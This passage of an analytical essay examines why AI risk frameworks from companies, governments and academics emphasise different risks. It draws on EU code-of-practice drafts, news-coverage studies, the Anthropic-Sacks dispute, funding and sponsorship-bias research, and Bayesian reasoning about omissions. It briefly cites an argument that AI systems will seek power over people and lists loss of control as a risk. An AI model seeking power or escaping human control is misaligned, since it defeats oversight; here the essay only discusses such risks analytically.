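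Politics may also have contributed. Three days before the renaming, the UK had joined the US in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the UK wanted to stay close to Washington. The change of governing party explains little by itself, because Labour had kept the institute's old name since the summer.

### How the EU code's list changed

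The EU code is the best documented case because its drafters, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, published three versions before the final one. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies could comment.

| Version | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six main risks | Main risk |
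| Second draft, December 2024 | Main risk, if large-scale and illegal | Main risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Main risk |
| Final code, July 2025 | Developers must consider it when looking for further risks | Main risk |

The first draft also had a separate heading for automated AI research, but it was gone by the third draft. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation stayed on the list throughout.

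The dispute over discrimination depended on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a large effect on the EU market or on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The drafters included the first condition in the code's own test for systemic risk. Discrimination does not fit that condition well, because a simple hiring program can discriminate as much as the most advanced model. Other parts of the Act also directly regulate AI in hiring and credit.

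Critics could cite the same definition because it names fundamental rights. A non-binding recital also lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the law, including Brando Benifei, told the Commission that making such risks optional was dangerous and undemocratic. Civil society groups raised similar objections, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected threats to reliable information.

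Developers and trade groups instead wanted a code that stayed close to the text of the Act and added no obligations to it, and they had separate workshops with the drafters. Campaigners blamed this access for the weaker treatment of rights. The third draft moved towards industry's position on discrimination but kept loss of control, and the drafters could have found the legal argument for the change without any lobbying. The drafts alone can't show whether the lobbying or the legal argument persuaded them.

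The final code was a compromise. Signatories must now look for further systemic risks to fundamental rights and to society, considering examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment. They must fully assess such a risk only if they identify it as systemic for their model, but they must always assess the four specified risks. The final code therefore mentions a broad range of social harms but gives priority to misuse and loss of control in what it requires signatories to do.

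The drafters changed their view of what the law covered, then partly changed it back after protests. New evidence is unlikely to explain these changes, because only eight months separated the first draft from the final text, and nothing in that period showed that discrimination by AI had become less common.

### Differences in news coverage

If politics shapes official lists of risks, similar differences should appear among authors who are neither companies nor regulators. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked for such differences in English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into the seven broad domains of Slattery and colleagues' repository. On 300 harms the researchers had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.90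 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Share of articles | Misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% | 24.2% |

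National news coverage is a poor guide to which AI risks a government will emphasize. Misuse was the leading topic in the press in four countries, while socioeconomic and environmental harm led in the US and South Africa. The American press gave misuse less space than the press in any other country studied, shortly before the US government made security its priority.

Allaham and colleagues grouped 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared more often in articles from left-leaning outlets (36.7%) than in those from right-leaning ones (25.7%).

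Most of these differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of articles even a weak association can be. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For a topic that an article either covers or does not, V is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of articles. For misuse, this gives √(46.9 ÷ 12,385) ≈ 0.06 for country and √(84.87 ÷ 7,893) ≈ 0.10 for political leaning in the US. For discrimination, V is about 0.05 for country and 0.12 for political leaning. Both topics were more closely associated with political leaning than with country, though neither association was strong.

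Surprisingly, right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more than left-leaning ones did (36.1% versus 24.9%). The two groups mostly worried about different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots skewed against conservatives and of an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. When covering safety failures, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems and weak safeguards.

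Official texts have the same ambiguity. The AI Action Plan and NIST's 2023 framework both object to bias in AI, so a coder who used a single category for bias would record them as agreeing.

The news figures have considerable limitations. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. Articles from the same outlet also resemble one another, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

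## Why author type and emphasis go together

At least seven explanations could account for a difference between company, academic and government frameworks, and several predict the same lists of risks. For example, a company that leaves out job losses may regard them as the government's responsibility, know little about them, or prefer not to discuss them. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction that most of the others do not share.

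| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Remit | Authors acknowledge risks outside their responsibility but leave them to others |
| Expertise and private information | Lists become more alike once the evidence is public |
| Commercial or political interest | Authors omit or soften costly risks even when they have good evidence of them |
| Funding | Authors with the same employer and research community differ by funder |
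| Recruitment | People hold their views before they join an organisation and keep them after leaving |
| Consultation | Lists move between drafts towards the views of the people consulted |
| Genre, date and length | Differences disappear among documents that match on all three |

### Responsibility, participation and values

Schiff and colleagues proposed three explanations for the sector differences in the 112 documents they studied. One is what an organisation believes it is responsible for. On this account, companies write about problems that affect their customers, governments write about national growth and employment, and non-governmental groups act as watchdogs over both. This fits the evidence fairly well, since even companies that worried about unemployment may have left the issue to governments.

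National strategies also show governments concentrating on risks to their own economies, some of which would not be obvious choices for a Californian software company. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) note that India's strategy included the risk that automation could move customer service and technical support work back to richer countries, and that Mexico's included the same risk for manufacturing.

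However, a remit is partly a choice. Companies favoured topics such as bias and transparency, which engineers can claim to fix, and a company that defines its job as building better products can avoid asking whether it should sell them. Remit and commercial interest would therefore lead to the same emphasis. Expert opinion favours a broader definition of developers' responsibility. In the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated the developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

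Schiff and colleagues' second explanation is the perceived role of stakeholders, or who an organisation thinks should take part in the decision. Documents written with wider participation tended to cover more topics, but this could be because they were longer. Participation can also be a formality if the drafters invite comments and then ignore them.

The EU's code of practice went through very wide consultation but still ended up with a short list of mandatory risks. Its drafters demoted discrimination and then partly restored it, so consultation seems able to expand or shrink a list, depending on who takes part and whom the drafters listen to.

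Schiff and colleagues' last explanation concerns underlying values, especially the tension between social and economic aims. They thought that companies' emphasis on social responsibility, combined with their narrow coverage, might be a sign of image-building. They were just as critical of governments that put growth first. If economic interest distorts lists of risks, it affects governments' lists as well as companies'.

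### Six motives for publishing

The same researchers had earlier developed a typology of motives for writing ethics documents. Its fullest version, in *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022), groups six motives into three pairs. The examples in the table come from the two papers.

| Pair | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Social responsibility | A 294-page guide from the engineers' association IEEE, with long discussions of human rights and well-being |
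| Goals | Competitive advantage | China's plan, which describes AI as a new focus of international competition |
| Strategies | Planning within the organisation | Qatar's blueprint for a national research system |
| Strategies | Intervention in the outside world, including regulation | A Microsoft book that advised waiting for AI to mature before regulating it |
| Signals | Appearing socially responsible | None attributed to a particular organisation |
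| Signals | Appearing to be a leader | Mexico's pride in joining an "elite club" of countries with AI strategies |

The motives can overlap. A company could publish principles to prevent harm, delay a law and get customers' attention all at once. Signalling can also be sincere, and the term "ethics washing" refers only to cases where an organisation advertises a commitment it doesn't have.

The typology is more useful for generating hypotheses than for explaining differences in emphasis, because different motives can produce the same emphasis. An organisation might emphasise fairness because it cares about fairness, or because the topic is popular and uncontroversial and helps it appear responsible. Schiff and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had no systematic method for inferring motives. A large organisation may also have several motives, since its lawyers, researchers and marketing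 staff can support the same document for different reasons.

### Expertise and private information

Authors may write about the risks they know, which could produce a lopsided list without any hidden motive. A developer can see attempts to misuse its models in its own logs, and can test new models before anyone outside the company has access. A hospital researcher is more likely to come across a diagnostic tool that works badly for some patients.

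Some evidence supports this explanation. Companies' attention to weapons and cyberattacks partly followed their own tests and investigations, and governments became more interested in cyberattacks after developers published findings about them. But private information can't easily explain what companies leave out. Developers' logs contain a great deal of evidence about which tasks people hand over to AI at work, yet none of the company policies coded in *AIR 2024* covered the disempowerment of workers. Developers can also test their models for bias more easily than outsiders can, but their frontier frameworks set no threshold for it.

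Expertise can also distort judgement without dishonesty. Specialists choose their subject because they think it matters, then spend years reading about how it could go wrong. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The researchers warn that this may have raised the ratings, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

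The same study also asked all the experts to choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. Specialists may know that overreliance is less dangerous than it looks to others. But the severity scale may also be poorly suited to gradual harm, and the two questions were different, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of expertise.

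### Commercial and political interest

The interest explanation most clearly predicts that authors will omit or soften risks that could lose them sales, votes or freedom of action, even when they have good evidence of those risks. The best evidence for this comes from cases where someone saw an organisation intervene. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. That month Google also parted with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

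These events show that a company can influence what its researchers publish, but not how often it does. Google staff later wrote most of the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which covers almost entirely harms that could embarrass a technology company. If employers simply suppressed unwelcome subjects, we would not expect such a paper.

Political interest has a similar effect in government. The US centre's priorities changed because its mandate changed in 2025, while its parent agency stayed the same, so the author type "government" can't explain the change.

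### The dispute over company warnings

The role of self-interest is hardest to assess when companies warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. Most industries play down the dangers of what they sell. People have explained AI companies' warnings as candour, as marketing, and as an attempt to obtain rules that burden rivals.

The dispute became unusually public in October 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of its co-founders, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*), and argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen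 to people's concerns.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

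Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a longer rebuttal, quoted by Market Briefs, in which he described the company's approach as making useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had also defended the company.

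The regulatory capture theory predicts that a company will support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The evidence from California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, is mixed. The law's main duties apply only to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei cited the exemption for smaller companies in his rebuttal as protection for startups. The exemption is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic used this law to crush small competitors, but weaker evidence against the charge that it sought an advantage over large ones. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a duty to publish one would add little work for it, while a large rival without a framework would have to write one.

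In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give a version of the marketing explanation. They treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype, since both make the technology seem extraordinarily powerful. Warnings do attract attention. When Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked in September 2026, a Fortune headline mentioned the company's losses, its rapid growth and its fear that AI could end humanity.

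But the attention warnings get doesn't show what the company intended. If warnings were mainly advertising, the company would presumably make them most prominent in documents meant to attract customers and investors. Mowshowitz thought the registration statement did nearly the opposite and played the danger down. The filing isn't good evidence of candour either, because the law requires the company to list risks in it.

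Timing is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic, so his concern can't have started as a way to sell the company's products or hamper its rivals. But a sincere belief can become profitable later, and a company may publicise the beliefs that help it and keep quiet about others.

The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in startups for a living, and strict rules could cost those companies money. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the accusation an outrageous lie. People can argue indefinitely about who benefits from a warning without settling whether it is accurate.

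### Funding from industry and philanthropy

Who funds the research may matter more than who employs the author. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at AI faculty in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

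Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such funding can improve a company's image, influence which questions researchers ask, and help it find sympathetic academics. Tobacco companies did all of this. But the count of AI faculty measures only exposure to industry money, because it does not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. It also covers just four prominent departments, which probably attract more corporate money than most. Academics and industry staff gave similar answers about risk in Field's survey, as one would expect if the money made academics think like companies, but they may also have had similar training.

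Philanthropy plays a comparable role in safety research. The field's largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, the year before Hendrycks and colleagues there published their overview of catastrophic risks. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding fellowships for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told *Politico* that this network was steering lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms.

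It is hard to tell whether funding shapes researchers' concerns or follows them. Open Philanthropy made advanced AI a priority because its leaders were already worried about it, and it supported people who agreed. Such grants can make a research community much larger without changing anyone's mind. They also don't guarantee a particular emphasis. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to start the research centre CSET in 2019, but CSET has written mostly about national security, competition and the AI workforce rather than human extinction.

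No study appears to have measured whether philanthropic funding changes the risks that researchers list. The available evidence shows who received money, and sometimes what they wrote afterwards, but not what they would have written without it.

### The sponsorship effect in medical research

Medicine has better evidence because researchers there have measured a sponsorship effect, a systematic difference between the conclusions of studies funded by an interested party and those of other studies. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined the evidence from 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for the medical research organisation Cochrane. Each paper had compared drug or device studies by sponsor.

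The table gives their main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that industry-sponsored studies and other studies reached the result equally often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
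| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The result for harms, the closest to a list of risks, is much less certain. Given its interval, sponsored studies could report favourable results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

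Sponsored studies were no worse than other studies on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks could not explain the bias. It could arise earlier, for example when a sponsor chooses a weak drug for comparison. Companies may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, so the ratios do not prove that sponsorship changed the results.

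This method doesn't transfer directly to lists of AI risks, mainly because it requires an agreed definition of a favourable result. A trial showing that a drug works helps the manufacturer. A list that puts human extinction first might hurt an AI company by inviting regulation, or help it by making its product seem powerful. The dispute over AI companies' warnings is partly about which of these is true, and a researcher classifying the lists would have to take a side in it before counting how many favour the companies.

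Medical reviewers can also compare many trials of similar drugs with different sponsors. But companies write nearly all usage policies and frontier safety frameworks, so there is no independent set to compare them with. And AI funding often supports a person or laboratory for years, which makes it hard to connect a grant to a single document.

Researchers could apply one part of the method to AI risk reports. Lundh and colleagues found less agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies, and a researcher could similarly compare a report's analysis with its summary. If the summaries in company reports were consistently more reassuring than the analyses, and those in independent reports were not, that would be evidence of a sponsorship effect, and the researcher would not have to decide which risks are real.

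### Recruitment of like-minded people

Organisations attract and hire people who share their concerns. Someone worried about losing control of AI is more likely to apply to Anthropic than someone who finds the idea absurd, so the company's documents would probably stress the subject even if managers never interfered.

Recruitment would also explain why the research community people belong to seems to predict their views better than where they work, both in Field's small survey and in the taxonomies that company staff have written.

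People who leave their employer could provide a better test. If recruitment is the main explanation, a researcher who moves from a company to a university should keep stressing the same risks. A sudden change after the move would point to remit, interest or internal review instead. Anecdotes about former employees who become critics suggest that some had been holding back, but those whose emphasis changes least attract no news coverage.

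### Confounding by genre, date and length

An apparent effect of authorship can also arise when authors have no influence at all. Suppose that misuse takes up 80% of every usage policy and 30% of every taxonomy, whoever writes them. Eight of ten company documents in a sample are usage policies and two are taxonomies. Only one of ten university documents is a usage policy, written for staff and students, and the other nine are taxonomies. The average share for misuse is then

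companies: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

universities: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

The companies appear to stress misuse twice as much, even though documents of the same genre have the same content in both sectors. Real documents vary more, but the differences among Anthropic's own documents show that genre can change emphasis considerably even when the author is the same.

Differences in publication date can also be mistaken for effects of authorship. If recent frontier safety frameworks are compared with academic principles from before 2020, some of the differences will reflect changes that happened everywhere after chatbots became common. Differences in length mainly distort comparisons of breadth.

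Companies publish usage policies because they have customers to regulate, so the genre is partly a result of the company's remit. Controlling for genre removes that part of the author's influence. It can show whether a company would write a different taxonomy from a university's, but not why companies publish so few taxonomies.

### Whether experts from different sectors judge severity differently

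If company staff and academics privately agree about which risks are worst, differences between their documents must come from something other than their beliefs about the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study led by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most obvious place to check whether they agree. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

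For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
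|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

These risks belong to different families. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, concentration of power is mostly a social harm, and dangerous capabilities could lead to either misuse or loss of control. The averages are also so close that a small disagreement between sectors could change the order.

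The published paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't break these ratings down by affiliation, so it can't show whether experts from different sectors disagree. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, because the sample includes 102 experts at universities but only 12 in government and nine known to work at frontier AI companies. About 44% of the experts rated dangerous capabilities. If that share held in every group, about 45 university experts and four from frontier companies gave a rating.

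The uncertainty in a comparison of those two averages, measured in standard deviations of the individual ratings, would be about

1.96 × √(1/45 + 1/4) ≈ 1.0

A gap would therefore have to be at least one standard deviation to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That is a very large disagreement, so a real but moderate one would probably go undetected. The top concerns question is slightly better because everyone answered it, but one frontier company employee's answer would still change that group's percentage by 11 points.

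By the later rounds, experts had also seen one another's answers and may have moved closer together, so ratings from the first round would be a better test of sector differences. The researchers have published their data, so someone could attempt the comparison if the anonymised files include employer type.

The study also shows how hard it is to judge a funder's influence. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. The experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, a finding that might interest a bank. However, fraud and cyberattacks are sufficient reason for that rating, and a single study can't show how the results would have differed with another funder.

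In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Companies that slow down for safety bear the losses, while others share the benefit. This gives developers a reason to do too little about a risk even if they describe it accurately, so their interests could affect what they commit to do more than which risks they list.

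### A study design that could separate the explanations

Employer, funder, genre and research community usually vary together, so a larger collection of documents would not be enough to show why author type and emphasis go together. A better study would combine an experiment with records of how people and documents change over time.

The experiment would recruit safety researchers and fairness researchers in equal numbers from companies, universities and governments. With 32 people in each of the six combinations, it would need 192 participants and have 64 from each type of employer. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two employers, since the required number per group is about

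2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

Participants would first rate the same list of risks privately and independently. A difference between research communities at this stage would suggest that recruitment or expertise matters, because nobody would yet have had to write on behalf of an organisation. The researchers would then give a random half of the participants confidential incident reports and test results from AI companies. If the ratings of company staff and academics converged among those who read this material, private information would explain part of the original gap.

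Next, each participant would write a one-page list of risks for a developer, a regulator or a university, chosen at random. The lists would all have the same genre, date and length. If safety researchers wrote about weapons for the developer and about jobs for the regulator, the body's remit would be a good explanation of the difference.

Commercial interest is harder to reproduce in an experiment, because an imaginary company has no real sales to lose. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that their list of risks would be confidential, and the other half that it would appear under their real employer's name. If the second group's lists were milder, that would be evidence of pressure from employers. Companies would have to let their staff take part, though, and those with the most to hide might refuse.

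Testing the effects of funding and consultation requires evidence from outside the experiment. Some funders score applications and support those above a cut-off, so researchers who narrowly won a grant should resemble those who narrowly missed one. Differences in their later work would be much better evidence of a funding effect than a list of who received money. For consultation, coders could compare the changes between drafts of a document with the comments received in between, without knowing which comments came from industry.

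Studying researchers who change jobs would help separate the influence of employers from the effect of whom they recruit. Suppose that misuse rises from 20% to 30% of the risks discussed by researchers who move from universities to companies, and from 20% to 26% among similar researchers who stay. The estimated effect of moving is (30 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 4 percentage points, because the other six points would probably have occurred without the move. People sometimes move because their interests have already begun to change, so the study would also have to check whether the two groups followed the same trend for several years before the move.

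## How far to trust a single framework

Until someone runs such a study, readers have to use risk frameworks without knowing exactly why the authors chose the risks in them. A sceptic could argue that nobody should rely on only one:

1. Every framework covers only some of the risks.
2. What it omits depends on its author's position.
3. A reader can't see the omissions from inside the document.
4. Therefore, no single framework should settle which risks matter.

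The conclusion is modest, because it still allows a reader to learn a great deal from one framework. The premises are not equally strong.

### Testing the premises

Every framework is almost certainly partial. The average document in Slattery and colleagues' repository covers a third of their 24 kinds of risk. Even the repository, which combines 74 documents, excludes documents in languages other than English and doesn't estimate how likely or severe any risk is.

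The claim about the author's position is weaker. Genre, length and date explain some omissions that seem to come from the author, and companies disagree with one another about cyberattacks and loss of control. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because a single framework would still miss most risks if authors omitted them at random. The author's position mainly affects how a reader can fill the gaps. Adding frameworks of any kind reduces random gaps, but filling gaps that similar authors share requires a framework from a different kind of author.

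Authors sometimes state in a document what it omits. NIST's generative AI profile, for instance, explains that it leaves out speculative future risks. But authors can declare only the omissions they know about, and readers are bad at noticing the others.

The best evidence that readers overlook what a framework leaves out comes from research on fault trees, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches, much as a risk framework does. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 study), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people trees of the reasons a car might not start. Some saw a full tree, while others saw one with several branches missing. Everyone estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, including a last branch for all other problems. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full tree, one of the other groups should have put about 47% of failures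 in the last branch, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing, so expertise doesn't reliably protect a reader from this mistake.

### The objection that this is a fallacy

Judging a claim by its source is a well-known error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within legal limits. The studies serve the owners' interests but could still be sound. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) discusses the related mistake of confusing how someone arrived at a belief with whether the belief is justified.

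*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* applies the objection to research funding. It argues that, except in cases of fraud, any corrupting influence on a study should be apparent from its protocol, design and analysis, so critics should examine those rather than the funder.

It is a fallacy to dismiss an argument because of who made it. Hendrycks and colleagues argued from three premises that some AI systems will seek power over people, and anyone can assess those premises without knowing who funded the Center for AI Safety. But an omission gives the reader no premise to assess. If a company's framework has no entry for job losses, the reader can only ask why it might be missing, and the answer depends partly on who wrote the framework. Considering the author in this case is not a fallacy, because the reader isn't rejecting anything the author claimed.

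Omissions are a problem even in medicine, where protocols are common. According to the Hastings Center's *Conflict of Interest in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice*, studies have linked financial conflicts to problems that include withholding negative data, which readers can't discover by reading the published paper more carefully.

Authors can make their omissions easier to check by publishing their method. Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in advance, explained which documents they excluded and why, and disclosed two rules they added later. Outsiders can often use this record to work out whether a risk is missing because of a rule, a coding decision or a gap in the literature. Usage policies rarely include such a record, so their authors' interests deserve more attention.

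Pointing out an interest is also not an accusation of dishonesty. Krimsky (2018) quotes a standard definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research. A person in that situation can still judge well. For a risk framework, the primary interest is an accurate account of the risks, and the secondary interest could be sales, votes, grants or donations.

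How much the author matters also depends on what the reader wants from the framework. A legislator may want evidence that a risk is real, an engineer may want a checklist, and a customer may want to know what a company will do.

### A framework as evidence that a risk is real

Few people can test for themselves whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so they have to rely on other people's testimony. Philosophers disagree about when this is reasonable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists treat testimony as similar to inference and place a relatively heavy burden on the listener, while anti-reductionists demand less. A reductionist would want positive evidence that a company's safety staff are competent and honest, whereas an anti-reductionist could believe them without it unless there was reason for doubt.

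The disagreement matters less here, because a conflict of interest can be a reason for doubt on either view. The reader also cannot simply switch to a source without such a conflict. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what we should do when all the experts may have biases or interests that differ from ours, and suggests that we are often in this situation.

An omission is harder to interpret than a statement, though it is sometimes excellent evidence. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of a railway timetable, which is supposed to list every stop, so if Oxford isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. The paper also reports a less clear-cut case, in which 95 students rated an applicant for a mathematics degree. A reference that praised only his punctuality and smart appearance lowered his rating when it came from his maths teacher. It had no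 reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term and would know little about his ability. When the teacher had already praised the applicant's mathematics, the same remark raised his rating.

The teacher's silence was informative because the teacher knew the answer and would have wanted to report good news. A company may also know how serious a risk is, but it might prefer to leave the risk out of its framework if mentioning it could reduce sales or invite regulation. Its silence is therefore unsurprising whether or not the risk is serious.

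Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a reader thinks a risk is equally likely to be serious or not. Let *a* be the probability that the author would list the risk if it were serious, and *b* the probability that the author would list it if it were not. The probability that the risk is serious is then

after listing: *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

after omission: (1 − *a*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

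The table applies this to four imaginary authors.

| Author | *a* | *b* | After listing | After omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to list a costly risk | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 36% |
| Lists almost everything | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Well informed and thorough | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| Benefits from the warning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% | 45% |

An author with an interest in leaving out a risk seldom lists it without good reason, so its warning is strong evidence that the risk is serious. Its silence is much weaker evidence that a risk is minor, because it would omit the risk half the time even if the risk were serious. A reader can therefore reasonably believe a company's warning about its own product without taking comfort from its silence about something else.

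An author who lists almost every risk, such as a lawyer drafting a securities filing, provides little evidence by including any particular one. Omissions by such an author are more informative but rare.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real authors, and the result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. If the reader had started out thinking there was only a 10% chance that the risk was serious, the reluctant author's warning would raise that to 36% instead of 83%.

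A warning may serve its author, as critics of AI companies' warnings argue. This applies to others too, since a non-profit that warns of catastrophe may attract donations and a researcher who warns of discrimination may attract grants. But a self-serving warning is still weak evidence for the risk as long as the author is more likely to give it when the risk is serious. Suspicion about motives can therefore justify giving a warning almost no weight, but not thinking the risk less likely than before. In the table's last row, the author is almost as likely to warn about a minor risk as a serious one, so the warning raises the probability that the risk is serious only from 50% to 56%.

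The reader can also check whether acting on a risk cost the company money. Advertising is a less plausible motive for delaying a profitable model because of a risk than for publishing an essay about the same risk.

### A framework as a checklist

An engineer who uses a framework as a checklist doesn't need to trust its author much, because each entry suggests something to look into, and even a biased author can make useful suggestions. Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use their 24 categories as a checklist in design reviews. Neil Thompson, a co-author, told ITPro that the team also planned to look for types of risk that everyone was overlooking (*MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*).

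Omissions are the main danger in a checklist, because people may stop looking once they have ticked every box. The usual remedy is to combine several frameworks, but its value depends on how similar they are. Suppose that each one covers a third of the risks, so that any one of them misses a given risk 67% of the time. If three frameworks omit risks independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

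(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

If the three frameworks miss the same risks, the chance that they all miss a given risk is still 67%. On a list of 24 risks, they would together miss 16, while three independent frameworks would miss about seven.

Three frameworks that each covered a different third of the risks would together cover all of them, so it helps to look for authors whose concerns differ as much as possible. Adding frameworks at random is a poor way to find neglected risks. Multi-agent risks, which come from interactions among several AI systems, appear in only 7% of the documents in the repository, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Three documents chosen at random would all omit multi-agent risks about 80% of the time, and AI welfare about 91% of the time.

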